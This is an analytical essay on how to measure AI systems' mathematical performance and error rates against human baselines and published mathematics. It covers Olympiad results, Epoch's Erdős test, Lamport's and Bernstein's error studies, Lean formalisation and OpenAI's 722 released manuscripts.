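The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, has stricter rules than Epoch's competition. Contestants work alone with pen and paper and have four and a half hours for three problems on each of two days. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 points within the students' time limit, the minimum for a gold medal. Olympiad coordinators marked Google's solutions, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its own.

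A model can do more work than a student in the same amount of time. Google said that its model explored several lines of reasoning at once before settling on an answer, which a student working alone cannot do.

In a related argument on the social network Mastodon that month, the mathematician Terence Tao said that students who might not reliably win a bronze medal under normal rules could reliably win gold under some altered ones. In his examples, a team leader might give the students several days for each problem, rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, or let them use the internet and algebra software. The six team members might work together, or each might write a solution and the leader would submit only the best one. If none was good enough, the leader could withdraw the team without anyone learning that it had taken part.

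Submitting only the best solution can have a very large effect. If each of six students independently has a 30% chance of solving a problem, at least one of them will solve it 88% of the time. The leader still has to recognise the correct solution, which is easier with a written proof than with only a numerical answer.

Silent withdrawal distorts the record in a different way. Suppose ten companies each enter a model with a 20% chance of a gold medal, and only the successful ones announce their results. The public would typically hear of two golds and no failures. Student results don't have this problem, because the Olympiad publishes every contestant's score. Tao declined to comment on results that companies reported themselves unless the companies had disclosed their methods before the competition.

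In Epoch's FrontierMath contest, the human teams could collaborate, search the internet and write programs, all of which the Olympiad forbids. A student's Olympiad score is therefore as hard to compare with a team's FrontierMath score as either is with a model's.

### Counting the failed attempts

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a stricter test on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof that the proof checker Lean accepts. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, and four other models solved none.

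Epoch then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, with larger budgets and varying setups. Over all attempts, the model solved five problems (7%) at least once. It solved one of them six times out of six, but two others only once in three attempts. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official test.

It would be accurate to report either that AI solved five open Erdős problems or that it failed at 97% of open Erdős problems. Readers can judge both claims because Epoch also reports the failures. By its figures, 14 of 192 attempts succeeded. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents its fixed problems and equal budgets as a remedy for isolated demonstrations, which are not a systematic study. Epoch adds that the most impressive results have come from AI companies that disclose little about their experiments.

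This test has no fair human baseline. It includes only problems that were still open in August 2026, so mathematicians had solved none of the 68 and their score is necessarily zero. A model's score of 3% therefore does not show that it is better at mathematics than they are.

### Which people count as "human"

Research outside mathematics shows how much a human baseline depends on choices that readers rarely see, such as which person should represent the group. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested 517 people and five models on working out the rules of small simulated worlds, and concluded that people did substantially better.

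With hundreds of participants, a researcher could use either the average or the score of a strong performer, such as the person at the 80th percentile, as the "human" score. If scores follow a bell curve with an average of 60% and a standard deviation of 12 points, the person at the 80th percentile scores about 70%. A model that scores 65% would then be above "human" by the first measure and below it by the second. The 80th percentile may be reasonable if many participants weren't really trying, but the researcher should state on any chart that the human bar doesn't represent the typical participant.

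Test conditions affect the human score as much as the choice of person does. *HumanVQA* (November 2026) audited 101 image benchmarks and found that more than a quarter of the reports gave a human score without the number of people tested. It then tested 153 people on questions from ten of these benchmarks. People got 67% right when they saw each picture for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of 20 models, 13 beat the people's score under the first condition and six beat their score under the second.

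One of the ten benchmarks had a published human score of 99%. In the new experiment, people scored 61% at best on a sample of its questions, even though they had only two answers to choose from. The fixed size of the pictures may have hidden small details that the original participants could see. Without a description of the original conditions, nobody can tell whether that explains the lower scores.

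*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard that would prevent some of this confusion. The standard, written after consulting 23 experts, is for tests of whether models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Researchers who report a human baseline should state who the participants were, how they recruited them and got them to perform at their best, how well the participants did, and how the human test differed from the model's. Researchers without a baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. The standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a badly designed baseline could still meet it.

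Epoch's account of its contest would do well on this checklist. Epoch describes the eligibility rules, the prizes, the tools and the spread of team scores, and notes that people effectively had eight attempts and the model one. OpenAI's table with the 97.6% score compares GPT-6 Astra only with other models. A similar rule for mathematics would also require OpenAI to explain why the table has no human score. The difficulty of recruiting specialists for 41 problems that can each take days would be a good reason.

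## Errors in mathematicians' published proofs

Epoch AI found the faulty FrontierMath problems by reviewing the collection. Nobody has done the same for mathematicians' published research papers, and a published proof has no answer key. An error becomes known only if a reader notices it and tells others. Estimates of how often refereed mathematics is wrong therefore range from below 1% to about half.

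### One reviewer and 84 papers

The best-known figure comes from the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who counted the errors reported in George Bergman's reviews of published papers for *Mathematical Reviews*. Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley, read the papers unusually carefully. Lamport's *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (2022) classifies the first 51 of these reviews and then all 84.

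| | First 51 reviews | All 84 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with an error | 17 (33%) | 28 (33%) |
| Papers with an incorrect result | 8 (16%) | 11 (13%) |

The row above the papers with incorrect results also includes those papers. Lamport counted a false statement in a proof or result as an error only if the author had believed it, which rules out misprints. He also excluded mistakes that looked easy to correct.

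For about ten years, Lamport said in talks that roughly a third of refereed papers contained incorrect theorems. In *Errors in Proofs*, Lamport (2019) apologised for overstating the finding and explained that a third contained an incorrect theorem or an incorrect proof. Fewer than half of those papers contained an incorrect theorem.

The standard error for 28 papers out of 84 is √(0.333 × 0.667/84), or about 5.1 percentage points, so a rough 95% confidence interval is 23% to 43%. For the 11 incorrect results, it is about 6% to 20%. These intervals cover only sampling error, which is how much the figures might change if Bergman had reviewed 84 other papers of the same kind and Lamport had judged them the same way.

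The papers were not a random sample, and all of them were in Bergman's own area, ring theory. Lamport sees no reason to expect very different numbers in other fields. In *The error rate of algorithm analyses* (Bernstein, 2025), the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein replies that such reasons are easy to imagine. For example, authors in one field may be more careless, or their proofs may rely on more results from earlier papers. He also points out that Lamport does not list the errors, so a sceptical reader would have to redo the whole classification.

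Lamport classified the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, and takes some comfort from finding 17 errors both times. But one review was borderline the second time, and Lamport counted it as reporting no error so that the totals would match. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

Bergman may also have missed errors. If Bergman caught 60% to 80% of the errors, as Panko's teams of software inspectors did, and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be between 42% and 56%, which is mostly above the interval.

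Two of the eight incorrect results in the first 51 reviews were wrong because they relied on two other papers in which Bergman had found errors. If the papers containing these two results had no other serious mistakes, only 15 of the 51 papers (29%) introduced an error of their own. A referee who checked every step but trusted the cited theorems would have accepted both.

As with spreadsheets, the error rate per step can be much lower than the rate per paper. If each paper had 500 independent steps and about one step in 1,200 contained a serious error, a third of all papers would contain at least one. That rate per step is far below the rate of slips in everyday calculation.

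### False theorems, broken proofs and misprints

Errors in papers differ greatly in importance. In 1961 Jan-Erik Roos published a theorem in abstract algebra that many people later used, and in 2002 Amnon Neeman published a counterexample showing that the theorem was false. Bernstein's list *Proof errors* includes this case and many others.

Sometimes only the proof is wrong. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes a mistake in a 2023 paper that Castillo-Ramirez co-wrote. The proof of one theorem misdescribes a property of certain functions, but the theorem still seems to hold once the description is corrected. A misprint does even less harm, because the author had the right statement in mind and an attentive reader can usually restore it.

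A missing assumption is harder to classify. One theorem in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of log ℓ. The bound fails when ℓ = 1, because log 1 = 0, but the paper does not state that ℓ must be at least 2. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) translates the main theorems of 50 recent papers into the language of the proof checker Lean. It reports that 7 of the 50 (14%) were false as printed because of missing assumptions, nearly all of them trivial. The rate would be close to zero if trivial slips were not counted.

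In other cases nobody knows whether the theorem is true. When Semyon Alesker retracted a 1999 *Annals* theorem in 2007, the notice read "We do not know if Theorem A is true."

A 2026 study by the group MathArena shows how much the definition of an error matters. Tim Gehrunger, one of the researchers, explains in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems of 656 papers from arXiv, where papers are posted without refereeing, and searched for counterexamples. Each counterexample was then verified and graded by severity.

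| What counts as an error | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A central claim needs reworking | 6% |
| Also errors with a simple repair | 36% |
| Also literal gaps where the intention is clear | 64% |

The middle figure, 36%, is close to Lamport's third only by coincidence, because more than four fifths of it consists of errors with a simple repair, which Lamport tried to leave out. A search for counterexamples also cannot find a broken proof of a true theorem. In 17 of Bergman's 28 faulty papers, the reviews reported errors only in the proofs.

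Many mathematicians believe that broken proofs of true theorems are much more common than false theorems. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* collects anecdotes supporting this view. Ralph Boas, who edited *Mathematical Reviews*, reportedly said that most new results were true but that perhaps half the proofs were wrong. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's papers for a collected edition, and all but one could be repaired without major changes to the theorems.

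Bergman's reviews give a less lopsided ratio of 17 to 11. Some of the 17 papers may also contain false theorems, since a reviewer can find a gap in a proof without finding a counterexample.

### Why few errors reach the record

Published corrections give the lowest estimates of the error rate. Bernstein cites a 2013 survey by Joseph Grcar, which found that well below 1% of papers in almost every area of mathematics had received a published correction. Bergman's rate is more than thirty times as high. Unless Bergman's papers had far more errors than most, journals correct only a small fraction of the errors a careful reader would find.

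The second explanation is more plausible, given how referees work. *Mathematical Proofs in Practice* (Frans and Kosolosky, 2014) quotes the mathematician Melvyn Nathanson, who says that many referees read the introduction, glance at the proofs and recommend publication if everything seems all right. Checking every line would take much longer because published proofs leave out steps. Readers usually cannot tell whether an author worked out a missing step and omitted it to save space, or never checked it.

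Refereed proofs can be wrong even when errors would have serious consequences. A 2007 paper claimed to prove that the disk encryption method XCB was as secure as the standard cipher it was built on, and XCB became a standard in 2010. A later refereed paper found an exploitable flaw for disk blocks of unusual length and gave a new security proof for blocks of normal length. In October 2024, two groups independently published fast attacks on blocks of normal length too, and one group identified the same fatal flaw in both refereed proofs.

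Corrections also take time. Alesker's retraction came eight years after publication, whereas Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three AI-written manuscripts within a day of posting them. A count of corrections therefore makes recent papers look more reliable than old ones, even if the error rate is the same.

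### An automated survey of arXiv

Automated reading could get around the shortage of careful readers. *From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) reports a survey of more than 37,000 arXiv papers by a system that Rivin developed with help from GPT-5 and Claude. In Rivin's examples, the system wrote its own proof of a result, compared it with the one in the paper, and gave a verdict such as "paper wrong, model correct", "paper incomplete" or "both wrong".

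The error rates in the full paper, dated 14 November 2025, differ from those in the abstract that Rivin submitted to arXiv ten days earlier.

| Field | Full paper | Online abstract |
|---|---|---|
| History and overview | 55 of 403 (13.6%) | not given |
| Dynamical systems | 2,347 of 20,666 (11.4%) | not given |
| Numerical analysis | 2,271 of 23,761 (9.6%) | 2,271 of 23,761 (9.6%) |
| Category theory | 228 of 3,720 (6.1%) | 0 of 93 (0%) |
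| Geometric topology | 16 of 446 (3.6%) | 862 of 13,209 (6.5%) |

Some of the changes could reflect further work, but the full paper also contradicts itself. It gives category theory an error rate of 6.1% in one place and 0% in another, and it calls 6.1% the lowest rate although geometric topology has 3.6%. The total number of papers is over 37,000 in the abstract and over 65,000 in the conclusion, while the fields in the table add up to 48,996. These inconsistencies make it hard to say which papers the rates describe, though they don't prove that the individual verdicts are wrong.

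A more serious problem is that Rivin does not report the system's false alarm rate or have other experts check a random sample of its verdicts. Rivin says that a mathematician is well placed to validate the results, and takes the system's discovery of errors in Rivin's own papers as a sign of objectivity. But a system that raised false alarms at random would also flag some of its developer's papers.

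The paper's headline examples are seven works by the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler. Only two received the verdict "paper wrong, model correct". Four received "both wrong", which means the system's own mathematics also failed, and one received "paper incomplete".

One of the published counterexamples to Euler's claim is faulty. It is an infinite sum of powers of *x* with exponents 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and so on. The paper says these exponents have "unbounded gaps", but the gaps are always 1 or 2. The example may still refute some version of the claim, but not for the reason given.

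The survey's error rates also depend on what it counts as an error. In category theory, 29% of the verdicts were "incomplete". Counting those as errors would make the field's error rate several times higher, even though mathematicians routinely leave out steps.

### How false alarms and misses distort a rate

Suppose that a share *t* of papers contain errors, that a detector flags a share *d* of those papers, and that it also flags a share *f* of the sound ones. Then

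share of papers flagged = *t* × *d* + (1 − *t*) × *f*

Two very different literatures can produce almost the same result. The table applies the formula to 1,000 papers, with made-up detection rates chosen to come close to the survey's 9.6% for numerical analysis.

| | 5% of papers wrong | 33% of papers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Share of faulty papers flagged | 60% | 27% |
| Share of sound papers flagged | 7% | 1% |
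| Faulty papers flagged | 30 | 90 |
| Sound papers flagged | 67 | 7 |
| Total flagged | 97 | 97 |

If 5% of papers are wrong, most of the flags are false alarms and the measured rate is almost twice the true rate. If 33% are wrong, nearly all of the flags are correct, but the measured rate is less than a third of the true rate. A detector that flagged 9.7% of sound papers would give the same total even if no paper contained an error.

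To tell these cases apart, someone has to check a sample of the flags and a sample of the papers that the detector passed. Checking the flags is the easier of the two when the detector supplies a counterexample. Castillo-Ramirez had AI check a few dozen published papers. It flagged mistakes in five, and all five flags were correct. This is encouraging, but even if a third of all such flags were false, five in a row would be correct about 13% of the time. Castillo-Ramirez does not know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers.

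A flagged error can also lie in the formal statement rather than in the paper. Browning and colleagues wrote their 50 formal statements by hand, reviewed them, and then had AI models compare them with the original papers. The models found significant problems in 18. Seven were the missing assumptions in the papers, and the other 11 were translation mistakes by Browning's team. The audit was meant to find those mistakes, but attributing all 18 problems to the *Annals* papers would give an error rate of 36% instead of 14%.

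Misses are harder to measure because someone needs to know about errors the detector did not find. Researchers can insert errors into papers or use errors that led to published corrections and retractions. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes both approaches and proposes a new test, MathErrataBench, of how well models find problems in research papers. Inserted errors, like those planted in spreadsheets, may not resemble natural ones. Errors that led to corrections may be easier than average to find, because somebody has already noticed them.

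The share of errors that a detector finds can also change over time. In MathArena's study, the rate of major errors fell from 6% in papers posted up to July 2026 to 1.5% (2 of 137) in those from August and September. If the rate had stayed at 6%, the chance of finding so few would be about 1%. Gehrunger thinks that some authors had already run an AI check and corrected what it found. That would reduce errors, but mainly the kinds that AI can detect. Gehrunger also suggests that models may have more difficulty finding errors in AI-generated arguments, in which case part of the fall would be due to missed errors.

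### Bernstein's plan for measuring the true rate

Bernstein considers it possible that fewer than 1% of papers with proofs contain errors, because people nearly always check proofs carefully, but also that more than 50% contain errors, because people hardly ever check carefully. Bernstein finds the existing evidence too weak to rule out either possibility, and proposes a way to rule out at least one.

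The plan starts with a random sample of 100 papers from a defined pool. For each paper, the investigator must publish either a computer-checked proof of the paper's claimed results or a counterexample to one of those results or to a step in a proof. An expert's opinion that a proof looks right or wrong is not enough. If the investigator finds a gap but no counterexample, the authors may be able to settle the matter.

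Bergman found errors in 28 of 84 reviewed papers, but this does not settle the question because the papers were not a random sample. A random sample of this size could easily separate the two possibilities. If only 1% of papers had errors, the chance of finding errors in at least 28 of 84 randomly chosen papers would be about 2⁻¹¹³, or one in 10³⁴.

The method can work even if some cases remain undecided. Suppose 25 papers had errors, 65 had computer-checked proofs and 10 remained undecided. The error rate in the sample would be between 25% and 35%. Allowing for sampling error at both ends widens this range to about 17% to 44%, which excludes both of Bernstein's possibilities.

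For a first trial, Bernstein chose papers posted in 2024 on a cryptography preprint server about algorithms for attacking cryptographic systems. A random number generator with a fixed starting point picks the papers, so anyone can reproduce the selection. Bernstein skips papers by recent co-authors.

The first paper gives a formula for the average running time of an algorithm. Within a day, Bernstein found a simple input on which the algorithm never stops, so the average is infinite. Such inputs are rare, and the formula may still be useful in practice, but the paper counts as an error because the result it claimed to prove is false.

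This definition is stricter than Lamport's. Bernstein avoids the word "serious" because its meaning depends on who is judging and errors that look easy to fix can have disastrous consequences. The resulting rate will therefore count harmless oversights together with fatal flaws. It will also describe recent preprints about cryptographic attacks, many of them unrefereed, rather than mathematics as a whole. Researchers could apply the same procedure to other pools of papers, for instance to test whether peer review makes much difference to the error rate.

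### Errors exposed by proof checkers

Bernstein expected each computer-checked proof to take a person between several days and a few weeks. AI agents have since made the work much faster. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a complete Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. The agents and their human supervisors completed the Lean proof in 24 days.

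Translating the proof exposed many errors, most of them minor: misprints, wrong entries in tables and missing assumptions. Axiom also counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most substantial involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that helps show that the list of building blocks is complete. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem's 1986 proof depended on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. Axiom proved the theorem in another way.

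The error rate implied by these 34 problems depends on what is counted. There was one problem per 440 pages, and at most 7% of the articles had errors, if each problem was in a different article. The project's page, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues), lists 715 papers and books, which would lower that percentage to 5%. It also shows an initial plan based on only 139 sources, which would raise it to 24%. If the whole classification is counted as one proof, the published proof was broken, although the theorem was true.

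Formalisation had exposed repairable errors before. In 2024 Antoine Chambert-Loir was helping to translate material for Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean when an error turned up in a decades-old proof by Norbert Roby. The lemma involved seems to be false. Wheeler (2024), in "Mathematicians found – and fixed – an error in a 60-year-old proof", quotes a *New Scientist* report that mathematicians quickly fixed the problem.

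A more recent project formalised a hundred-page proof behind a major result in quantum computing. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) reports that the formalisation uncovered two problems with conditions in the published theorem and several errors in intermediate estimates. The autoformalisation system repaired them all and later obtained a sharper bound than the original.

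These projects are a poor guide to the average paper, because people choose to formalise important theorems that many experts have already studied. The repairs also show that a theorem can pass a computer check even though its published proof is faulty. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) warns that an AI system translating a proof into Lean may change the argument until Lean accepts it. Lean's check then establishes that the formal theorem is true, but not that the mathematician's original argument is correct.

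This also matters for Bernstein's plan. If an investigator or an AI system repaired a broken step without recording it, the paper would count as correct. The measured error rate would then be closer to the rate of false theorems than to the rate of faulty proofs, which was two and a half times as high in Bergman's reviews.

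## OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The next day it withdrew three of them, or 0.4%. Bergman's reviews, described above, reported errors in a third of the published papers. A withdrawal rate after one day is very different from a rate of errors found by review, so the roughly 80-fold difference between these figures does not measure the model's reliability relative to that of professional mathematicians.

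### What OpenAI posted

The manuscripts address 372 open problems in fields such as geometry, algebra and computer science. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took as much computing as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

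*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. One of the most important manuscripts, at 199 pages, proves that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. OpenAI obtained this result outside its standard procedure, so it probably took far more than three hours of computing.

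The online repository for OpenAI's manuscripts carries a warning that they are at different stages of verification and that some results without a computer-checked proof "could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*).

Retraction Watch reports that all three withdrawals were caused by one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Leech and colleagues counted 14 other proofs that had needed repairs by 10 October. In mid-November the number of withdrawals was still three.

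### Why 0.4% is not comparable to a third

Bergman read each paper closely, whereas the 0.4% is based on errors people noticed in about a day, when few could have read even one of the longer manuscripts properly. If a third of the 722 manuscripts contained errors, about 241 would be faulty, and the three withdrawals would be just over 1% of them. Careful readers who found errors at Bergman's rate would find three faulty manuscripts by reading nine.

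Withdrawal is also a much stricter criterion than error. Of Bergman's 28 faulty papers, only 11 had a result known to be wrong, and the other 17 might have been repaired instead of withdrawn. Counting the 14 repairs as well as the three withdrawals raises OpenAI's figure from 0.4% to 2.4%, if each repair was to a different manuscript. Lamport might not have counted some of the repaired mistakes, because he left out those that looked easy to correct.

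A closer human equivalent is the share of published papers that receive a correction, which the 2013 survey found to be well below 1% in almost every field. OpenAI's rate was higher, reaching 2.4% in only four days. This does not show that the model makes more errors than mathematicians, because correcting a file in an online repository is much easier than publishing a correction in a journal, and hundreds of claimed solutions to well-known problems attract more readers than an ordinary paper.

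The two collections were also selected differently. Bergman's papers had passed refereeing, and all of them were in ring theory. OpenAI chose which manuscripts to release, and they cover many fields and are often about harder problems. A long proof of a famous conjecture has more steps where an error can occur than a short paper on a routine question.

### One mistake in three manuscripts

The three withdrawn manuscripts contained only one original error between them, so they did not fail independently. If they had, a 95% confidence interval for the share withdrawn would run from about 0.1% to 1.2%. One such error is compatible with a long-run average of 0.03 to 5.6 per release of this size. If each error led to three withdrawals, the interval would widen to between 0.01% and 2.3%. Both intervals cover only errors that readers find within a day and that OpenAI considers serious enough for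 a withdrawal.

Other manuscripts in the release also depend on one another. One proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. According to Leech and colleagues, the proof uses two new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed by 10 October. If the paper's own argument and the two borrowed results each had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the proof would have about a 14% chance of being wrong (1 − 0.95³).

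In other cases the model avoided this kind of dependence. It proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many computing problems are hard to solve even approximately. Fortnow's list also includes separate manuscripts that prove some of these consequences from established results, so an error in the proof of the conjecture would not affect them.

Human papers also depend on each other, and two results in Bergman's reviews failed because of errors in the papers they cited. But mathematicians usually build on papers that others have had time to read. For these manuscripts, the model wrote both the new results and the papers that rely on them, and OpenAI posted them together.

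### Solving, being correct and catching errors

Three different rates can all pass for the model's reliability:

- The **share of attempted problems solved** is 372 out of about 4,000, or 9.3%, if any progress counts. If only full solutions count, it is about 5.9%.
- The **share of released manuscripts that are correct** is unknown. At least three were wrong, and at least 14 others had something to repair.
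- The **share of errors caught before release** is also unknown, because it depends on how many wrong proofs the model wrote and how many of them OpenAI held back.

The first rate is low because the problems are hard, which doesn't indicate carelessness. A mathematician who works on ten open problems and solves one has not made nine mistakes. The other 3,600 or so attempts count as errors only if the model presented a false proof as a true one. It was wrong in about nine attempts out of ten if it did so every time, but it may have made hardly any errors if it always admitted failure. The number of attempted problems is not enough to determine how often it did either.

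There is no equivalent figure for mathematicians, who rarely publish a list of the problems they gave up on. AI companies have not always published one either. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results from another model, each with a computer-checked proof (*Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*). Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not disclosed how many problems the model had failed to solve. The August release is therefore good evidence that its results are correct, but it provides no evidence about the model's success rate. In October OpenAI disclosed the number of attempts but posted many proofs that no computer had checked.

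Checking before release can make a careless author look as reliable as a careful one. Suppose that a share *e* of an author's proofs are wrong and that checks catch a share *c* of the wrong ones without rejecting any correct ones. Then

error rate after release = *e*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *ec*)

The table applies this to three imaginary authors who each write 1,000 proofs.

| Wrong proofs written | Share caught | Proofs released | Wrong proofs released |
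|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99% | 505 | 5 (1.0%) |
| 100 | 90% | 910 | 10 (1.1%) |
| 20 | 50% | 990 | 10 (1.0%) |

A reader who only wants to use the released theorems can treat the three authors alike. The choice of author matters to someone who asks for a new proof and can't check it, because the chance that the proof is wrong is 50%, 10% or 2%, depending on the author. The same applies to mathematicians, who publish papers only after rereading them, getting comments from colleagues and usually satisfying a referee.

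### What the Lean code adds

About 45% of the manuscripts come with some code for the proof checker Lean, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics. Leech and colleagues report that 42% have a complete Lean certificate, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that about a third of the results came with formal proofs.

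The three sources may be counting different things. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the manuscript's main theorem. If the remaining 252 or so each belong to a different manuscript, they cover about 35% of the 722 manuscripts. That would match Quanta Magazine's figure, but could be a coincidence.

None of the withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. This is weak evidence that Lean helps prevent errors, because about 55% of all the manuscripts had no Lean code. Even if Lean made no difference, a single error would more likely than not have been in one of them.

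The better reason to trust a Lean proof is that Lean rejects a proof of any length if a single step is invalid, for example because of a sign error. For the result about the zeta function, a reader who trusts Lean doesn't have to check 199 pages, but still has to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. According to Leech and colleagues, that statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

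Someone also has to run the code, which can be difficult. Xena's post describes examining Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at the company's request. Its author's computer ran out of memory, but the code ran successfully after Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean itself has also had a bug of the kind that can let a false proof through. The post nevertheless says there is no reason to expect OpenAI's proofs to fail such tests, though people have not yet done all of them.

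### When the formal statement is not the intended theorem

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the theorem the author had in mind. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. The table shows three ways to get the formal statement wrong.

| Mistake in the formal statement | Result | Could a proof pass? |
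|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* and *c* may be zero | False, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³ | No |
| *n* must equal 3 | True, but only a special case | Yes |
| *n* must be at least 3 and also less than 3 | True only because no such *n* exists | Yes, trivially |

The mistake with zero is Xena's example. It is easy to make because Lean's natural numbers include zero. It does little harm, since the resulting statement is false and nobody can prove it. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because Lean accepts its proof, which can look like a proof of the full theorem.

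One of OpenAI's manuscripts claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, in all dimensions. The main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the manuscript, which Xena considers impressive but which is not the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the manuscript's main theorem, but a reader who assumed that Lean code always did so would be wrong for about 13% of the theorems with code (38 of 290).

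Axiom's formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups is much harder to check than nine lines about the zeta function, because it depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list, and considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. If a definition were wrong, the list would probably lack a real group, so the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. The proof is weaker evidence that the list has no unnecessary extra entry, because the theorem might still be true with one.

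People also make mistakes in formal statements. Browning and colleagues made mistakes in 11 of their 50 translations (22%). Comparing this rate with the 13% for OpenAI's code would be unfair, because many of the 38 theorems probably had formalisations that were unfinished rather than wrong.

AI translations have also improved quickly. Quanta Magazine reports that a May 2026 paper from Meta, which claimed to formalise 26 textbooks, was full of errors. By the autumn, independent experts were satisfied with the formalisations by Anthropic and Axiom.

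### How mathematicians judge AI-written proofs

Published comments on OpenAI's manuscripts are often about the writing. On the social network Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a commentator who found most or all of the papers hard to read, even for experts. The commentator expects that people will eventually read the proofs, fix them where necessary and write clearer versions. This may be quick in some cases, since someone had already asked Claude for a better version of the Unique Games proof and received one.

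Poor writing can lower the measured error rate, because readers often miss mistakes in arguments they cannot follow. Mathematicians also leave out steps in their papers, but readers can write to them and ask, and a teacher can ask a student to explain a line. Readers outside OpenAI cannot question the model that wrote these manuscripts.

Leech and colleagues describe the need for repairs as normal in frontier mathematics, which suggests that the manuscripts resemble mathematicians' drafts in this respect. A person could also have made the sign error. Students often lose signs, and so did the experts who wrote the FrontierMath problems, if the commentary on FrontierMath is right. The withdrawals alone do not show whether the model's error was a slip or a systematic mistake.

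Experts have to mark complete proofs for a more systematic judgement, and First Proof, an exercise in February 2026, was designed for this. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, 11 mathematicians contributed ten unpublished problems from their own research and gave AI systems one week to solve them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that an internal model attempted all ten, and that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

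OpenAI first said that six of the model's solutions to the ten problems were likely to be correct, then withdrew its claim for one of them. If the remaining five are correct and the other five are wrong, the model's error rate was 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 81%. OpenAI had initially recognised four of the five wrong proofs, so it caught 80% of the errors before making its claim. Both percentages are very uncertain because there were only ten problems.

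First Proof has no useful human baseline. The contributors had already solved the problems, so their score is 100% by design, just as the human score on the open Erdős problems was zero. They also had much more than a week, and at least two of the problems had been open for years before the contributors solved them. A fairer baseline would be the score of other specialists in the same fields, given one week and no help from the contributors.

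Google's 2025 Olympiad solutions allow a fairer comparison, because the coordinators who marked them also mark the students' proofs. But those problems are for school students and have known solutions. A marker who knows how a proof should go will find errors more easily than a referee reading a new 200-page argument.

### A blind comparison with mathematicians' papers

A fair test would give the same referees a mixture of human and AI-written papers without telling them which is which. The AI sample could include one randomly chosen manuscript for each of OpenAI's 372 problems, or for a random subset of them, so that closely related papers would not count several times. Each AI manuscript would need to be matched with a human-written paper of similar length, in the same field, with a similar kind of claim.

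The human papers should be first versions of preprints, because the AI manuscripts had not been refereed. They should also date from before mathematicians began checking their drafts with AI, a practice that may explain the recent fall in errors that MathArena found.

Hiding the authorship would be difficult. Any specialist would know that no person had proved the Unique Games Conjecture, and might recognise the model's style. The organisers could choose less famous results, or give referees only a self-contained part of a longer proof. They could also have one AI system rewrite both sets of papers in the same style, but they would have to check that it didn't add or remove errors. At the end, each referee should guess whether a person or a model wrote each paper. If the guesses were right much more than half the time, the test would not have been blind.

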